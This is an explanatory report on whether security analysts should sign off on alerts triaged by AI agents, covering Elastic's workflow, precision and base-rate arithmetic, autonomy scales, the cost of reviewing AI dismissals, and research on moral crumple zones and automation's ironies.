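# Human sign-off on AI-triaged security alerts: workload and accountability

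## What an analyst signs when AI triages the alerts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of intrusion and responds to them. Most of its work begins with an alert, a notice monitoring software issues when activity on a laptop, server or account matches a pattern someone has marked as suspicious. Alert triage is deciding whether to close an alert as harmless or investigate it further. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training organisation SANS Institute, found that close to 100% of the SOCs that answered do alerting and triage.

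The most junior staff usually do the triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the common division of labour, in which first-tier analysts do the initial triage, second-tier analysts investigate incidents, and third-tier analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats.

Several companies now sell AI agents (language models that can run searches and use other software tools) to do the first-tier work. Many SOCs that use them still require an analyst to approve the result. This recorded approval, called the sign-off, formally makes the decision the analyst's, even when the AI did all of the investigating.

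### One alert, handled twice

Suppose a company's release software logs in to a cloud provider through a machine account, which normally only programs use. An engineer has written a detection rule, in effect a saved search over the company's logs, that raises an alert whenever a machine account connects from a home broadband address. The rule fires and a ticket appears in the queue.

A first-tier analyst opens the ticket and reads what the rule looks for. She finds out who owns the address, checks what the account did after it connected, searches for other alerts from the same machine and looks at how colleagues closed earlier tickets from this rule. None of that settles the matter, so she messages the engineer who looks after the account, and he replies that he was testing a release from home. Her verdict on the alert can be benign, malicious or uncertain, and she chooses benign. She picks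 a closure reason from a menu, writes two lines on what she found and closes the ticket.

With an AI agent, the analyst receives the same ticket half finished. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act in the SOC* (2026), an opinion piece that promotes the vendor Exaforce, describes a real case similar to the invented one. Exaforce's software traced suspicious activity on a machine account at the company Invisible Technologies to a residential address, which turned out to belong to a workspace that employees shared. The security team only had to confirm this explanation instead of finding it themselves.

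Elastic, which sells search and security software, has published how its own security team's system works, including parts of the prompts. The workflow starts with ordinary database queries, without any AI. These fetch the investigation guide, a set of instructions that the company's detection engineers attach to each rule. They also fetch personnel details, including whether the user joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90, and the tickets that analysts closed for the same rule over the past 30 days, with the reasons for closing them.

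Three agents then run one after another. The Pattern Finder compares the new alert with the old tickets and reports, among other things, what percentage of them were false positives or benign. The L1 Investigation Agent ("L1" means first tier) follows the investigation guide, runs its own searches and returns a structured report. The report contains a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 100%, a reason of at most 50 words, a sentence on what the malicious version of this activity would look like and whether the alert matches it, a list of other alerts from around the same time, and the text of the searches. The Summarizer condenses the report, without investigating, into a comment on the ticket and a message in Slack, the team's chat application. Its template specifies an opening of one or two sentences, "Written for an analyst who has 5 seconds".

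The analyst signs off on a ticket that has separate fields for the AI's verdict, the AI's confidence and the analyst's closure reason. The workflow fills in the first two, and the analyst must choose the third. The "AI Incorrect?" switch and the box for explaining what the AI got wrong are optional. Analysts can also skip the form by pressing a "Close Case: AI Correct" button in Slack, which assigns the ticket to them, writes the closure notes, tags the ticket and closes it.

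Apart from the tag, tickets closed manually and tickets closed with the button can look very similar. Each has an analyst's name, a closure reason and some notes. The notes on a manually closed ticket contain what the analyst found, or at least chose to write, while an analyst who uses the button only accepts notes written by software.

### Two kinds of error

An AI agent can wrongly escalate an alert or wrongly dismiss one. Escalating means passing the alert to a person as suspicious or unresolved, so escalating a harmless alert takes up some of an analyst's time. Dismissing means judging the alert benign and either closing it or proposing to close it, so dismissing an alert from a real attack may leave an intruder undetected. The table gives invented figures for an agent that triages 10,000 alerts.

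| | From a real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalates | 18 | 182 | 200 |
| AI dismisses | 2 | 9,798 | 9,800 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Precision, the share of escalations that were right, is 18 out of 200, or 9%. Recall, the share of real attacks that the agent escalated, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The agent raised a false alarm on fewer than 2% of the harmless alerts, but precision is still low because the base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks, is only 0.2%. Harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false escalations than correct ones.

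Real base rates can be lower still. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, the agent in the table, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, would escalate about 200 harmless alerts for each real one. The base rate is low partly because engineers deliberately write broad detection rules. A rule that misses an intrusion is worse than one that fires too often, and employees also do much of what intruders do, such as logging in from a new place.

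The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a poor measure of an agent's performance. The agent in the table classifies 98.2% of alerts correctly, but an agent that dismissed every alert would be correct 99.8% of the time and catch no attacks.

Elastic reports that the "correctness" of its AI verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after the team gave the agents more context. The company calculates correctness by comparing the AI's verdict with the analyst's closure reason, so the figure measures how often the two agree, and it does not show how the AI did on the few tickets that mattered. When agreement was at 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries, and to that extent their closure reasons were independent of it. By the time it reached 92%, they were double-checking the summary and closing the ticket. The extra context is a good reason to expect better verdicts and may explain most of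 the gain, but some of the rise could also come from analysts following the AI.

The closure reason an analyst picks also affects how the system triages later alerts from the same rule, because the Pattern Finder is prompted to treat that reason as the truth. An analyst who corrects a bad verdict therefore improves the material for the next alert, while one who approves a wrong dismissal adds a false precedent.

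### Four arrangements

Sign-off on every ticket is one of several ways to divide the work. Most of these ways fall into four arrangements, which differ mainly in how they handle dismissed alerts.

| Arrangement | What the analyst sees | What the record shows for a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person closes every ticket | Every alert, with the AI's report and proposed verdict | An analyst's name and closure reason, beside the AI's verdict |
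| The AI closes and a person reviews a sample | Some of the tickets that the AI has already closed | The AI's verdict and rationale, plus a reviewer's finding on the sampled tickets |
| The AI closes and nobody looks | Nothing, unless a later incident leads back to the ticket | The AI's verdict and rationale |
| The AI escalates and a person confirms or rejects | Only the alerts that the AI calls malicious | The AI's verdict and rationale; analysts' names appear on escalations alone |

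Elastic's internal system belongs in the top row. The product it sells can also work without a signature on each ticket. According to Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, version 9.5 of its security software classifies an alert as a true positive, a false positive or inconclusive, and attaches a note with its confidence and rationale. Customers can also let the software automatically close false positives above a confidence threshold they set, but this option is off by default. Elastic advises customers to start with the notes alone, compare them with what their analysts would have done, and turn on automatic closing once they trust the results.

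No analyst signs off on an alert that this feature closes. An engineer or SOC manager made the decision earlier, for many alerts at once, by choosing the model, the participating rules and the threshold. The threshold offers limited protection because it applies to the AI's own estimate of its confidence. It stops low-confidence dismissals but lets through confident ones that are wrong. Unless someone goes back to check a sample of the closed tickets, a customer who turns the feature on reviews none of them.

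In a resolve-benign protocol, the AI closes the alerts it judges benign, and analysts review only those it calls malicious. Defenders of this protocol hold that human attention does more good on escalations than on dismissals. Analysts can correct the AI's false alarms but not its wrong dismissals. With the figures in the earlier table, they would open 200 tickets instead of 10,000 and find 18 of the 20 attacks. The other two would be among the 9,800 tickets that no analyst opened.

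One SOC can run several of these arrangements at once. According to Help Net Security, most teams start by having the AI investigate and recommend an action for an analyst to approve, then let it act alone on the categories of alert where it has a record of accurate conclusions. A team might let the AI close junk mail reports without review but still require an analyst to sign off on any alert involving an administrator's account.

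### Where they fall on a scale of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) offers a five-level scale for comparing such arrangements, adapted from the standard scale for self-driving cars. At Level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At Level 1, the AI scores alerts and recommends steps, and analysts decide. At Level 2, it prepares an action and waits for analysts to approve or refuse it based on a concise notification. At Level 3, it carries out defined tasks by itself, while analysts review its work periodically or step in when it flags something uncertain or new. At Level 4, it runs whole functions of the SOC, and analysts occasionally audit its decisions.

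Elastic's internal workflow lies between Levels 1 and 2, and the one-click button puts it nearer to Level 2. Reviewing a sample fits the periodic review of Level 3. A resolve-benign protocol combines two levels, because the AI acts alone on dismissals, as at Level 3, but waits for a person on escalations, as at Level 2. An arrangement in which nobody looks doesn't fit the scale, since even Level 4 includes audits. For alert triage, the design by Mohsin and colleagues is more cautious than a resolve-benign protocol, because the AI dismisses false positives automatically at Levels 2 and 3 but analysts stay involved with the dismissed alerts.

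They also give a formula for how much autonomy a task should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1, and the two λ terms are weights. With illustrative values of 0.4 for complexity, 0.8 for risk and 0.5 for both weights, the formula gives 0.52 (Level 2) when trust is 0.2, and 0.7 (the bottom of Level 3) when trust is 0.5. When trust is 1, the result is 1, however risky the task.

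The recommended autonomy therefore depends heavily on how trust is calculated. The framework uses a weighted sum of the AI's explainability, performance history and certainty. If a SOC measures performance history by how often analysts agree with the AI, as a team with Elastic's dashboard easily could, then approvals given without thought would raise measured trust, and the recommended autonomy would rise with it. The framework sets human involvement at 1 − A, where A is autonomy, so an analyst who spends twenty minutes on a ticket and one who presses the button after five seconds count as equally involved. The paper warns that too much trust leads people to overlook errors, but the formula has no term for this.

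### How common AI triage is

The newest figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a survey of 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, run by Strike48, a start-up that sells AI agents for SOCs. In the survey, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC. People carry out the agents' actions or approve them in advance, according to 47%, while 30% reported high or full autonomy. The questions covered agents in general, so the share that uses them for triage could be lower.

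The SANS survey, which has vendor sponsors but covers a broader subject, suggests that practice is less settled. Crowley found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools and that only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Where there is no defined workflow, individual analysts use the tools as they see fit, and Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". Tickets in those SOCs may have no field for the AI's verdict, and an analyst can sign for an AI's work without anyone being able to tell afterwards.

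### What the signature is for

A SOC might want a person to approve an AI verdict in order to catch errors, assign responsibility, leave an audit trail or correct the AI. One click does not serve all four purposes equally well. It assigns responsibility once the analyst's name is recorded, whatever the analyst read beforehand. If the audit trail already holds the AI's verdict, rationale and searches, the click adds little beyond who accepted them and when. Correcting the AI requires analysts to record why they closed alerts, and to judge independently enough that they sometimes contradict the AI.

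Catching errors is the most demanding part of sign-off, because the analyst needs the time, the evidence and the willingness to disagree with the AI on the rare ticket it gets wrong. Clicking Elastic's button takes seconds, records the decision under the analyst's name and sets a precedent for the next alert. Does it also prevent wrong dismissals? If not, is the signature still worth requiring?

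## Should a person review what the AI dismisses?

Hardly anyone disputes that an analyst should look at the alerts an AI escalates, but people disagree about the ones it dismisses, which make up most of the queue. Some want an analyst to approve every dismissal, some want analysts to see none, and others would decide based on what is at stake. Most people who argue about this in public work for companies that sell security software or services, and vendors hold all three positions.

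### The case for reviewing every dismissal

A wrong dismissal, unlike a wrong escalation, never reaches an analyst who could correct it. *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, a blog post by D3 Security, which sells AI triage software, notes that no ticket is filed for an auto-closed alert. The mistake is discovered only if investigators later trace a breach back to the closed alert.

An agent could make up for this by investigating harder before it dismisses an alert than before it escalates one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that common agent designs don't. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a security search system and gave each agent one alert at a time. The agent chose what to look up, then dismissed or escalated the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from known attacks. The five designs, all running on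 GPT-4.1 (a model from April 2025, well behind current ones), dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The agents ran about as many searches before dismissing as before escalating, and four of the five designs found fewer records before dismissing.

Many of the wrong dismissals followed searches that found nothing. One agent design, ReAct, reads each result before choosing its next search. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the agent looked in the wrong place, and an analyst who reads the list of searches may be able to tell which.

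Analysts also know things the AI cannot look up. David Brown and Robert Lyons, who run security at the vendor Andesite, write in CIO's *The case for keeping humans at the helm* (2026) that "Analysts pattern-match across context that a machine simply doesn't have", such as recent changes in the business. Tsegai and colleagues agree that some alerts stay ambiguous until someone supplies facts about the organisation, such as what a server is for or whether anyone had approved maintenance that night. They add that an agent could look these up if a company connected it to the right records. Elastic's agents, for example, already receive personnel details. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that nobody has written down, like the engineer's test from home that explained the invented alert in the previous section.

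Brown and Lyons also argue that a person must be responsible for each decision. They say that after an incident, a security chief has to show a board or a regulator that a person exercised judgement, and that "the AI said so" will not be an adequate defence. Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, says in an article by Leehealey, an executive at the agent vendor Strike48, that accountability for security decisions "cannot be transferred". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, favours naming a person for a practical reason, because accountability changes how people behave more than how machines do. An analyst who may have to explain a dismissal has a motive to check it.

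That reasoning supports making someone accountable for the alerts the AI closes, but that person need not be the analyst on shift. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a field technology chief at Splunk, which sells security software, places responsibility with named leaders, usually the chief information security officer. A leader who decides which kinds of alert the AI may close can be accountable for those closures without anyone signing off on each one.

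Brown and Lyons name two further problems that build up slowly when no one reviews the AI's dismissals. First, an unreviewed mistake sets a false precedent for later alerts. Second, junior analysts learn the job by triaging ordinary alerts, so a SOC that stops giving them any may run short of experienced staff later.

Some companies promise full review. *AI-Accelerated. Human-Validated. MDR you can trust*, a sales sheet for Critical Start's service that handles other companies' alerts, says "Every agent proposes. A qualified human approves." and applies this policy to threat alerts of low, medium and high severity. It also describes a rules engine that has filtered out about 99% of events for more than a decade, with analysts validating the rest. The closest a person comes to deciding on a filtered event is accepting the rule that removes it, so most individual events go unseen even under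 this policy.

Some treat full review as temporary. In *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, Asplund interviewed an unnamed security chief whose analysts make the final decision on every closure the AI recommends. The chief wanted to keep this review until the company had more historical data, but would consider letting AI agents close false positives and duplicates on their own within twelve months.

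### The case for reviewing none

Under the opposing approach, analysts see only threats that the software has already validated. Mike Nichols of Elastic calls this "Alert Zero" and considers it the defining goal for a SOC that uses AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026).

Defenders of letting AI dismiss alerts without human review compare it with what SOCs did before they had AI. Help Net Security's *Why SOCs are moving toward autonomous security operations in 2026* (2026) reports that the average mid-sized company received more than 4,000 alerts a day in late 2025. It argues that no team of first-tier analysts can investigate so many accurately, so teams tune out the noisy ones. A survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, cited in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, found that more than half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The Hacker News'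 *From Triage to Threat Hunts* (2026) points out that AI agents can investigate every alert, whatever its severity. An alert that no analyst would have opened therefore gets more scrutiny than before, even if the AI dismisses it.

This is a good argument about the alerts that SOCs used to ignore, but it doesn't cover the ones that analysts used to open, where the AI's investigation replaces a person's. For those, the case for no review depends on how well people investigate alerts, and the quality of their work varies. The Hacker News (2026), in an article critical of companies that triage alerts for others, notes that the quality of an investigation depends on who is on duty, how long the queue is and what time of night it is. Even experts looking at the same case sometimes disagree. In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), five security engineers with three to eight years' experience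 labeled test cases as attacks or false alarms, and pairs of engineers agreed on 94.2% of them.

The remaining argument against reviewing dismissed alerts is that analysts could spend the time on alerts that are more likely to be attacks. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, a Microsoft study, concludes that "there is little benefit to exposing analysts to emails the agent judges non-malicious". In the previous section's invented table, an escalated alert was about 440 times as likely to be an attack as a dismissed one. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the 200 escalations would take 17 hours, and reviewing the 9,800 dismissals would take 817.

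Once analysts have finished with the escalations, though, reviewing dismissals competes with other work, such as searching for intruders who raised no alert or rewriting the rules that produce the noise. Elastic lists both among the jobs that analysts put aside when the queue is full. Both are worth doing, but nobody can say that an hour of either is 440 times as productive as an hour spent reviewing dismissals.

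### Letting the stakes decide

Many practitioners take a middle position and would send some decisions to a person and leave the rest to the AI. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (2026), Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, sort actions by asking, "if the automated response is wrong, how hard is it to undo?" The AI may look up extra information about an alert by itself, because nothing breaks if it does so needlessly. A person decides whether to cut a live server off from the network, because customers may depend on it. Cancelling a password is easy to undo if software issues a new one automatically, but hard if the employee has to wait two days for the help desk, so the AI could do it alone in the first case but would need a person's decision in the second.

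Badlani and Bansal assign alert triage to the AI because they consider it reversible. Anyone can reopen a closed ticket, but they need a reason to, and the attacker carries on in the meantime. A dismissal is easy to reverse if later evidence will lead someone back to it, and nearly permanent otherwise. Their principle therefore supports leaving only the first kind of dismissal to the AI.

Badlani and Bansal would also have the AI just make recommendations at first, as Elastic advises its customers, and let it close a type of alert by itself only once its accuracy on that type passes a threshold. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity* that reviewing the AI's completed investigations matters most in the first 90 to 180 days. He wants a person to be able to step in wherever an action could disrupt essential systems.

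Whether a person should review a dismissal can also depend on the value of the machine or account behind the alert. A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the AI information about how critical each machine is before it chooses to escalate or close an alert. The agent escalated known malware on a critical personnel computer and closed an odd web request from a software-building system. It got all six test alerts right, but six alerts are too few to show much beyond how such a system would work.

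D3 Security warns about silent dismissals but rejects a return to human-only triage. It would add a rule that if a search failed or a source was unreachable, the AI may not close the alert and must pass it to a person with a list of what it could not check. This rule would catch searches that failed outright, but not an agent that ran a working search in the wrong place, which was the more common problem in what Tsegai and colleagues describe.

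### When a review pays for itself

All three camps are making claims, mostly without numbers, about whether a review is worth what it costs. Four quantities decide that:

- q is the chance that a dismissed alert came from a real attack.
- d is the catch rate, the chance that a reviewer notices and reverses the dismissal if it was wrong.
- L is the loss the company avoids by catching the attack now.
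- c is the cost of one review.

A review saves money only if the alert was real and the reviewer notices. The chance of both is q × d, and the saving when both happen is L, so the average benefit of a review is q × d × L. Reviewing pays when

q × d × L > c

and the smallest loss that justifies it, the break-even L, is c ÷ (q × d).

Suppose that 1 dismissed alert in 10,000 is real and that each review takes five minutes and costs $5, for an analyst paid at $60 an hour. Reviewing 10,000 dismissals then costs $50,000 and gives the SOC one chance to catch an attack. The break-even L is $50,000 ÷ 0.54, or about $93,000, at the catch rate of 0.54 in Bono's trial, and $1 million at a catch rate of 0.05.

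Badlani and Bansal cite IBM's estimate that the average data breach in 2025 cost $4.44 million. At that cost, and with the higher catch rate, reviewing every dismissal would pay for itself if 1 in 48 of the wrongly dismissed attacks became an average breach. With the lower catch rate, more than 1 in 5 would have to.

L is smaller than the cost of the breach whenever the SOC would have found the intruder anyway. Most intrusions involve several steps, and each step may raise another alert. If a later alert has a 90% chance of exposing the attack before it does any harm, catching an average breach in review saves only 10% of its cost, or $444,000. In the illustration, that justifies review at a catch rate of 0.54 but not at 0.05.

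An AI agent can wrongly dismiss a large share of attack alerts but miss a much smaller share of attackers, because one attacker can set off many alerts. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, 126 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker guessing the names of folders on a web server, and 94 came from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. An agent that dismissed half the alerts from one scan would still have escalated the other half, and an analyst needs only one of them to find the scan.

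But later alerts offer less protection if the same AI judges them. An agent that misread the first step of an attack may misread the next one for the same reason, especially if it consults earlier closures, as Elastic's does. The five designs that Tsegai and colleagues first tested all missed the same 26 attack alerts.

L also depends on how soon the review happens. MSSP Alert's *A fast verdict on a broken detection is still the wrong answer*, a guest post by the vendor Conifers, cites estimates that criminals take 29 minutes to spread beyond the first machine and about 72 minutes to go from first access to stealing data. An analyst who reviews the dismissal the next morning may be too late to prevent the theft. She could still shorten the intrusion considerably, because companies take 241 days on average to identify and contain a breach, according to an IBM figure cited in *CORTEX* (2025).

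The $5 in the illustration covers only wages. If spending the same five minutes on something else, such as an unopened escalation, would have been worth another $20, the review costs $25, and the break-even L at a catch rate of 0.54 rises from $93,000 to about $463,000. This matters most for a SOC that is behind on its escalations.

Sorting by stakes means applying the rule to each type of alert. With q at 1 in 10,000 and d at 0.54, a $5 review is worth $108 on average for an alert on a database whose loss would cost $2 million, but only 54 cents for one on a test laptop whose loss would cost $10,000. Intruders often start on an unimportant machine and move to an important one, however, so L for the laptop has to include the loss of anything an attacker could reach from it.

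The rule doesn't count the value of a signature as a record of who decided. A company that must be able to name a person for each dismissal may want to pay for reviews even if they catch no mistakes, because they provide that record.

### How often agents dismiss real attacks

SIR-Bench is one of the more detailed measurements of how well an agent triages alerts. Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) tested their own agent. They turned 129 patterns from past incident records, with customers' details removed, into 794 test cases. For the attacks, software built a realistic cloud environment and carried out the intruder's steps in it, leaving genuine log entries for the agent to find. For the false alarms, it carried out harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator's routine work.

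The agent detected 97.1% of the true attacks, missing 14 of 475. It rejected 73.4% of the false alarms overall but only 47.8% of those involving malicious files, probably because its logs recorded what people did to the cloud account but not what ran inside each machine.

Begimher and colleagues compare these results with estimates for second-tier analysts, who they say detect about 85 to 90% of true attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The estimates come from "SOC operational data" and describe people working under time pressure. No analysts triaged the 794 cases for comparison with the agent. The figures make it plausible that the agent misses fewer attacks than a hurried analyst, but they can't establish by how much, or whether the analysts' cases were similarly difficult.

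Nor do the headline percentages give q directly. The agent dismissed 248 cases, of which 14 were attacks, so q within the benchmark was about 1 in 18. But attacks made up 60% of the cases, and in a SOC's queue they are far rarer. If b is the base rate, r the share of attacks the agent escalates and s the share of harmless alerts it dismisses, then

q = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)s]

The table applies this formula to three agents at a base rate of 0.2%, the rate from the previous section's invented example. Two of the agents are from Tsegai and colleagues. The single-pass agent, the best of their original five designs, makes a few searches and then decides. The other, AIDA, is their own design. In AIDA, one agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an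 alert than to escalate it. The last column still assumes a $5 review and a catch rate of 0.54. The last two columns are illustrations, since they assume that each agent would keep its error rate on a real queue.

| Agent | Attack alerts wrongly dismissed in its test | q at a 0.2% base rate | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass agent | 40.4% | 1 in 1,200 | $11,000 |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 1 in 15,900 | $147,000 |
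| AWS agent | 2.9% | 1 in 12,400 | $115,000 |

The single-pass agent and AIDA run on the same model, yet the better design makes a wrong dismissal about 13 times rarer and raises the break-even L by the same factor. Full review may therefore be justified for a weak agent but not for a strong one. The base rate matters even more. At 0.01%, the rate at the large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, each q in the table would be about 20 times smaller and each break-even L about 20 times larger. The AWS agent's break-even L would be $2.3 million.

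An agent can also lower q by escalating more. At a base rate of 0.2%, the AWS agent would send analysts about 2,660 harmless alerts out of every 10,000, along with 19 or 20 real ones. Its dismissals would be fairly safe, but reviewing its escalations alone would take 13 times as long as in the previous section's example.

### What the two sides have to settle

The disagreement depends largely on q, d and c, and vendors publish figures that can be mistaken for measurements of q. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* reports customer trials in which software from the vendor Stellar Cyber closed 8,047 tickets as false positives and analysts agreed with its verdicts 99.7% of the time. Stellar Cyber still keeps a review step, because one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident". If the 0.3% disagreement rate held for the closed tickets, analysts would dispute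 about 24 of them, but the article doesn't say how many disagreements involved an attack that the software had dismissed. Like Elastic's correctness figure, this one measures only agreement, so to estimate q a SOC has to investigate some dismissals from scratch, for instance a random sample.

The catch rate of 0.54 comes from phishing emails, and reviewers may do better or worse on other alerts. The rate may also fall as agents improve, because the mistakes that remain are harder to see. Three of the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed came from log entries identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and a process number. A reviewer looking at the same log would have had little more information than the agent did. If a SOC installs a better agent, q and d could therefore both drop, and each drop would weaken the case for review.

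The two sides also can't settle c, the cost of a review, separately from d, the share of wrong dismissals it catches, because a quicker review costs less and presumably catches less. At $60 an hour, a five-second click costs about 8 cents. If it caught just 1 wrong dismissal in 111, it would catch as many attacks per dollar as a $5 review with a catch rate of 0.54, but it would miss the other 110.

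## Does sign-off give analysts blame without control?

Signing off on the AI's decisions can expose an analyst to blame. If she approves each dismissal in five seconds, she may catch few of the AI's mistakes, and her name will be on the ones she misses. When a dismissed alert turns out to be a real intrusion, her employer can point to her approval, and the vendor can say that its software only made a recommendation. Critics of this kind of oversight argue that it protects the organisation and the vendor while exposing the person with the least power over the outcome.

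### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame for its failures, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Unlike the car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This may be intentional or accidental.

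One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

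Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they took the public blame although managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. The designers had also built a control room that hid the information operators most needed.

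An empty search result can mislead an analyst much as the full tank misled the operators. If she reads only the investigation summary, the result looks reassuring even if the agent searched in the wrong place.

Rules can also shift blame towards the operator. Elish explains that under US certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to save the plane, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers click the turn signal to "sign off" on each lane change their cars made. A vendor that requires an analyst to approve every verdict can shift blame much as the autopilot's maker can, by describing any wrong dismissal as a failure of review.

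Operators aren't always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the software. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain. After a breach, by contrast, investigators may find the approved ticket early, and the searches attached to it make it look as though the analyst could have known.

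None of Elish's cases involves a SOC, and she studied public perceptions of blame in accidents that made headlines. A first-tier analyst is unlikely to be blamed in the news. The blame would mostly come inside the company, in an incident report or a performance review, where fewer people will ask who designed the system the analyst was using.

### Oversight as permission

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human review can make a bad system easier to adopt. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, on the oversight of algorithms such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. He defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision, a definition that also covers sign-off. He finds that most research suggests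 people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. Because the policies depend on people being able to do it, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm with "a false sense of security" and leave low-level staff to answer for the harm.

Figures from the previous section show how this could happen in a SOC. Tsegai and colleagues' single-pass agent wrongly dismissed 40.4% of attack alerts. Suppose a company buys such an agent anyway because analysts will approve every verdict. If they catch 54% of wrong dismissals, the rate from Bono's phishing trial, about 19% of attack alerts are still missed. If they catch 5%, about 38% are. AIDA, the better design, missed 3.1% without human review. In this illustration, the company relies on sign-off and so accepts at least six times as many missed attack alerts as AIDA would have produced alone.

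Green would make an agency justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide by themselves. A private company has no public to consult, but its board could ask for the same evidence before counting sign-off as a safeguard.

His argument is narrower when applied to alerts. Some of the algorithms he discusses affect people's liberty or welfare benefits, and he thinks such decisions call for human judgement of the individual case. Closing a false alarm doesn't give anyone a comparable claim to human judgement. So in a SOC, his objection depends on whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a company could answer it with measurements showing that its reviewers catch a high proportion of them.

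### Monitoring work that one no longer does

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control systems, explained why reviewers might do badly even when they try. In a passage that Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes, she describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them, but still needs them for whatever is too hard to automate. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for them, and their skills decline because they no longer use them. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence that a person who supervises automation must be skilled in what it does.

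Elish describes a possible example, Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control back to the crew. The plane stalled, and one of the two junior pilots raised its nose when he should have lowered it. Both had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they monitored more than they steered.

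The equivalent in a SOC is an analyst who approves AI investigations all day and rarely carries one out. Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Here the AI investigates the routine alerts, and the analyst keeps the difficult part, which is noticing what a well-written report omits.

Pilots and plant operators may have only minutes to take over by hand, whereas an analyst can stop and search the logs if the queue is short enough. She can also keep in practice by investigating escalations. The loss of skill should therefore be worst at companies where some staff only approve dismissals and others investigate.

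### When blame is fair

Analysts can owe an explanation for a decision without deserving blame for it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, defines accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, and responsibility as something closer to the duty to complete a task. Blame requires more than either, because people ordinarily excuse someone who couldn't have known what was wrong or couldn't have acted differently. An employee reviewing a machine's work therefore deserves blame only if they had knowledge, control, enough time and the authority to refuse.

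An analyst reviewing alerts that an AI has dismissed can read its report on each one and open the logs for more detail. But she may not know how often the AI is wrong about that type of alert, which she needs to know to decide how closely to check. A course on AI might not help. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites a study of medical decision software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did.

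The analyst fully controls the verdict on each ticket but almost nothing else. She doesn't choose the model, the searches it runs or the number of tickets she receives. If the company never collected the log that would have exposed the attacker, being more careful wouldn't help her. At 600 dismissals per eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each.

An analyst has the authority to refuse if she can leave a ticket unsigned when she can't check it properly, and nobody penalises her for the backlog. If the only options on the form are "AI correct" and "AI incorrect", she can't record that she didn't have time to find out.

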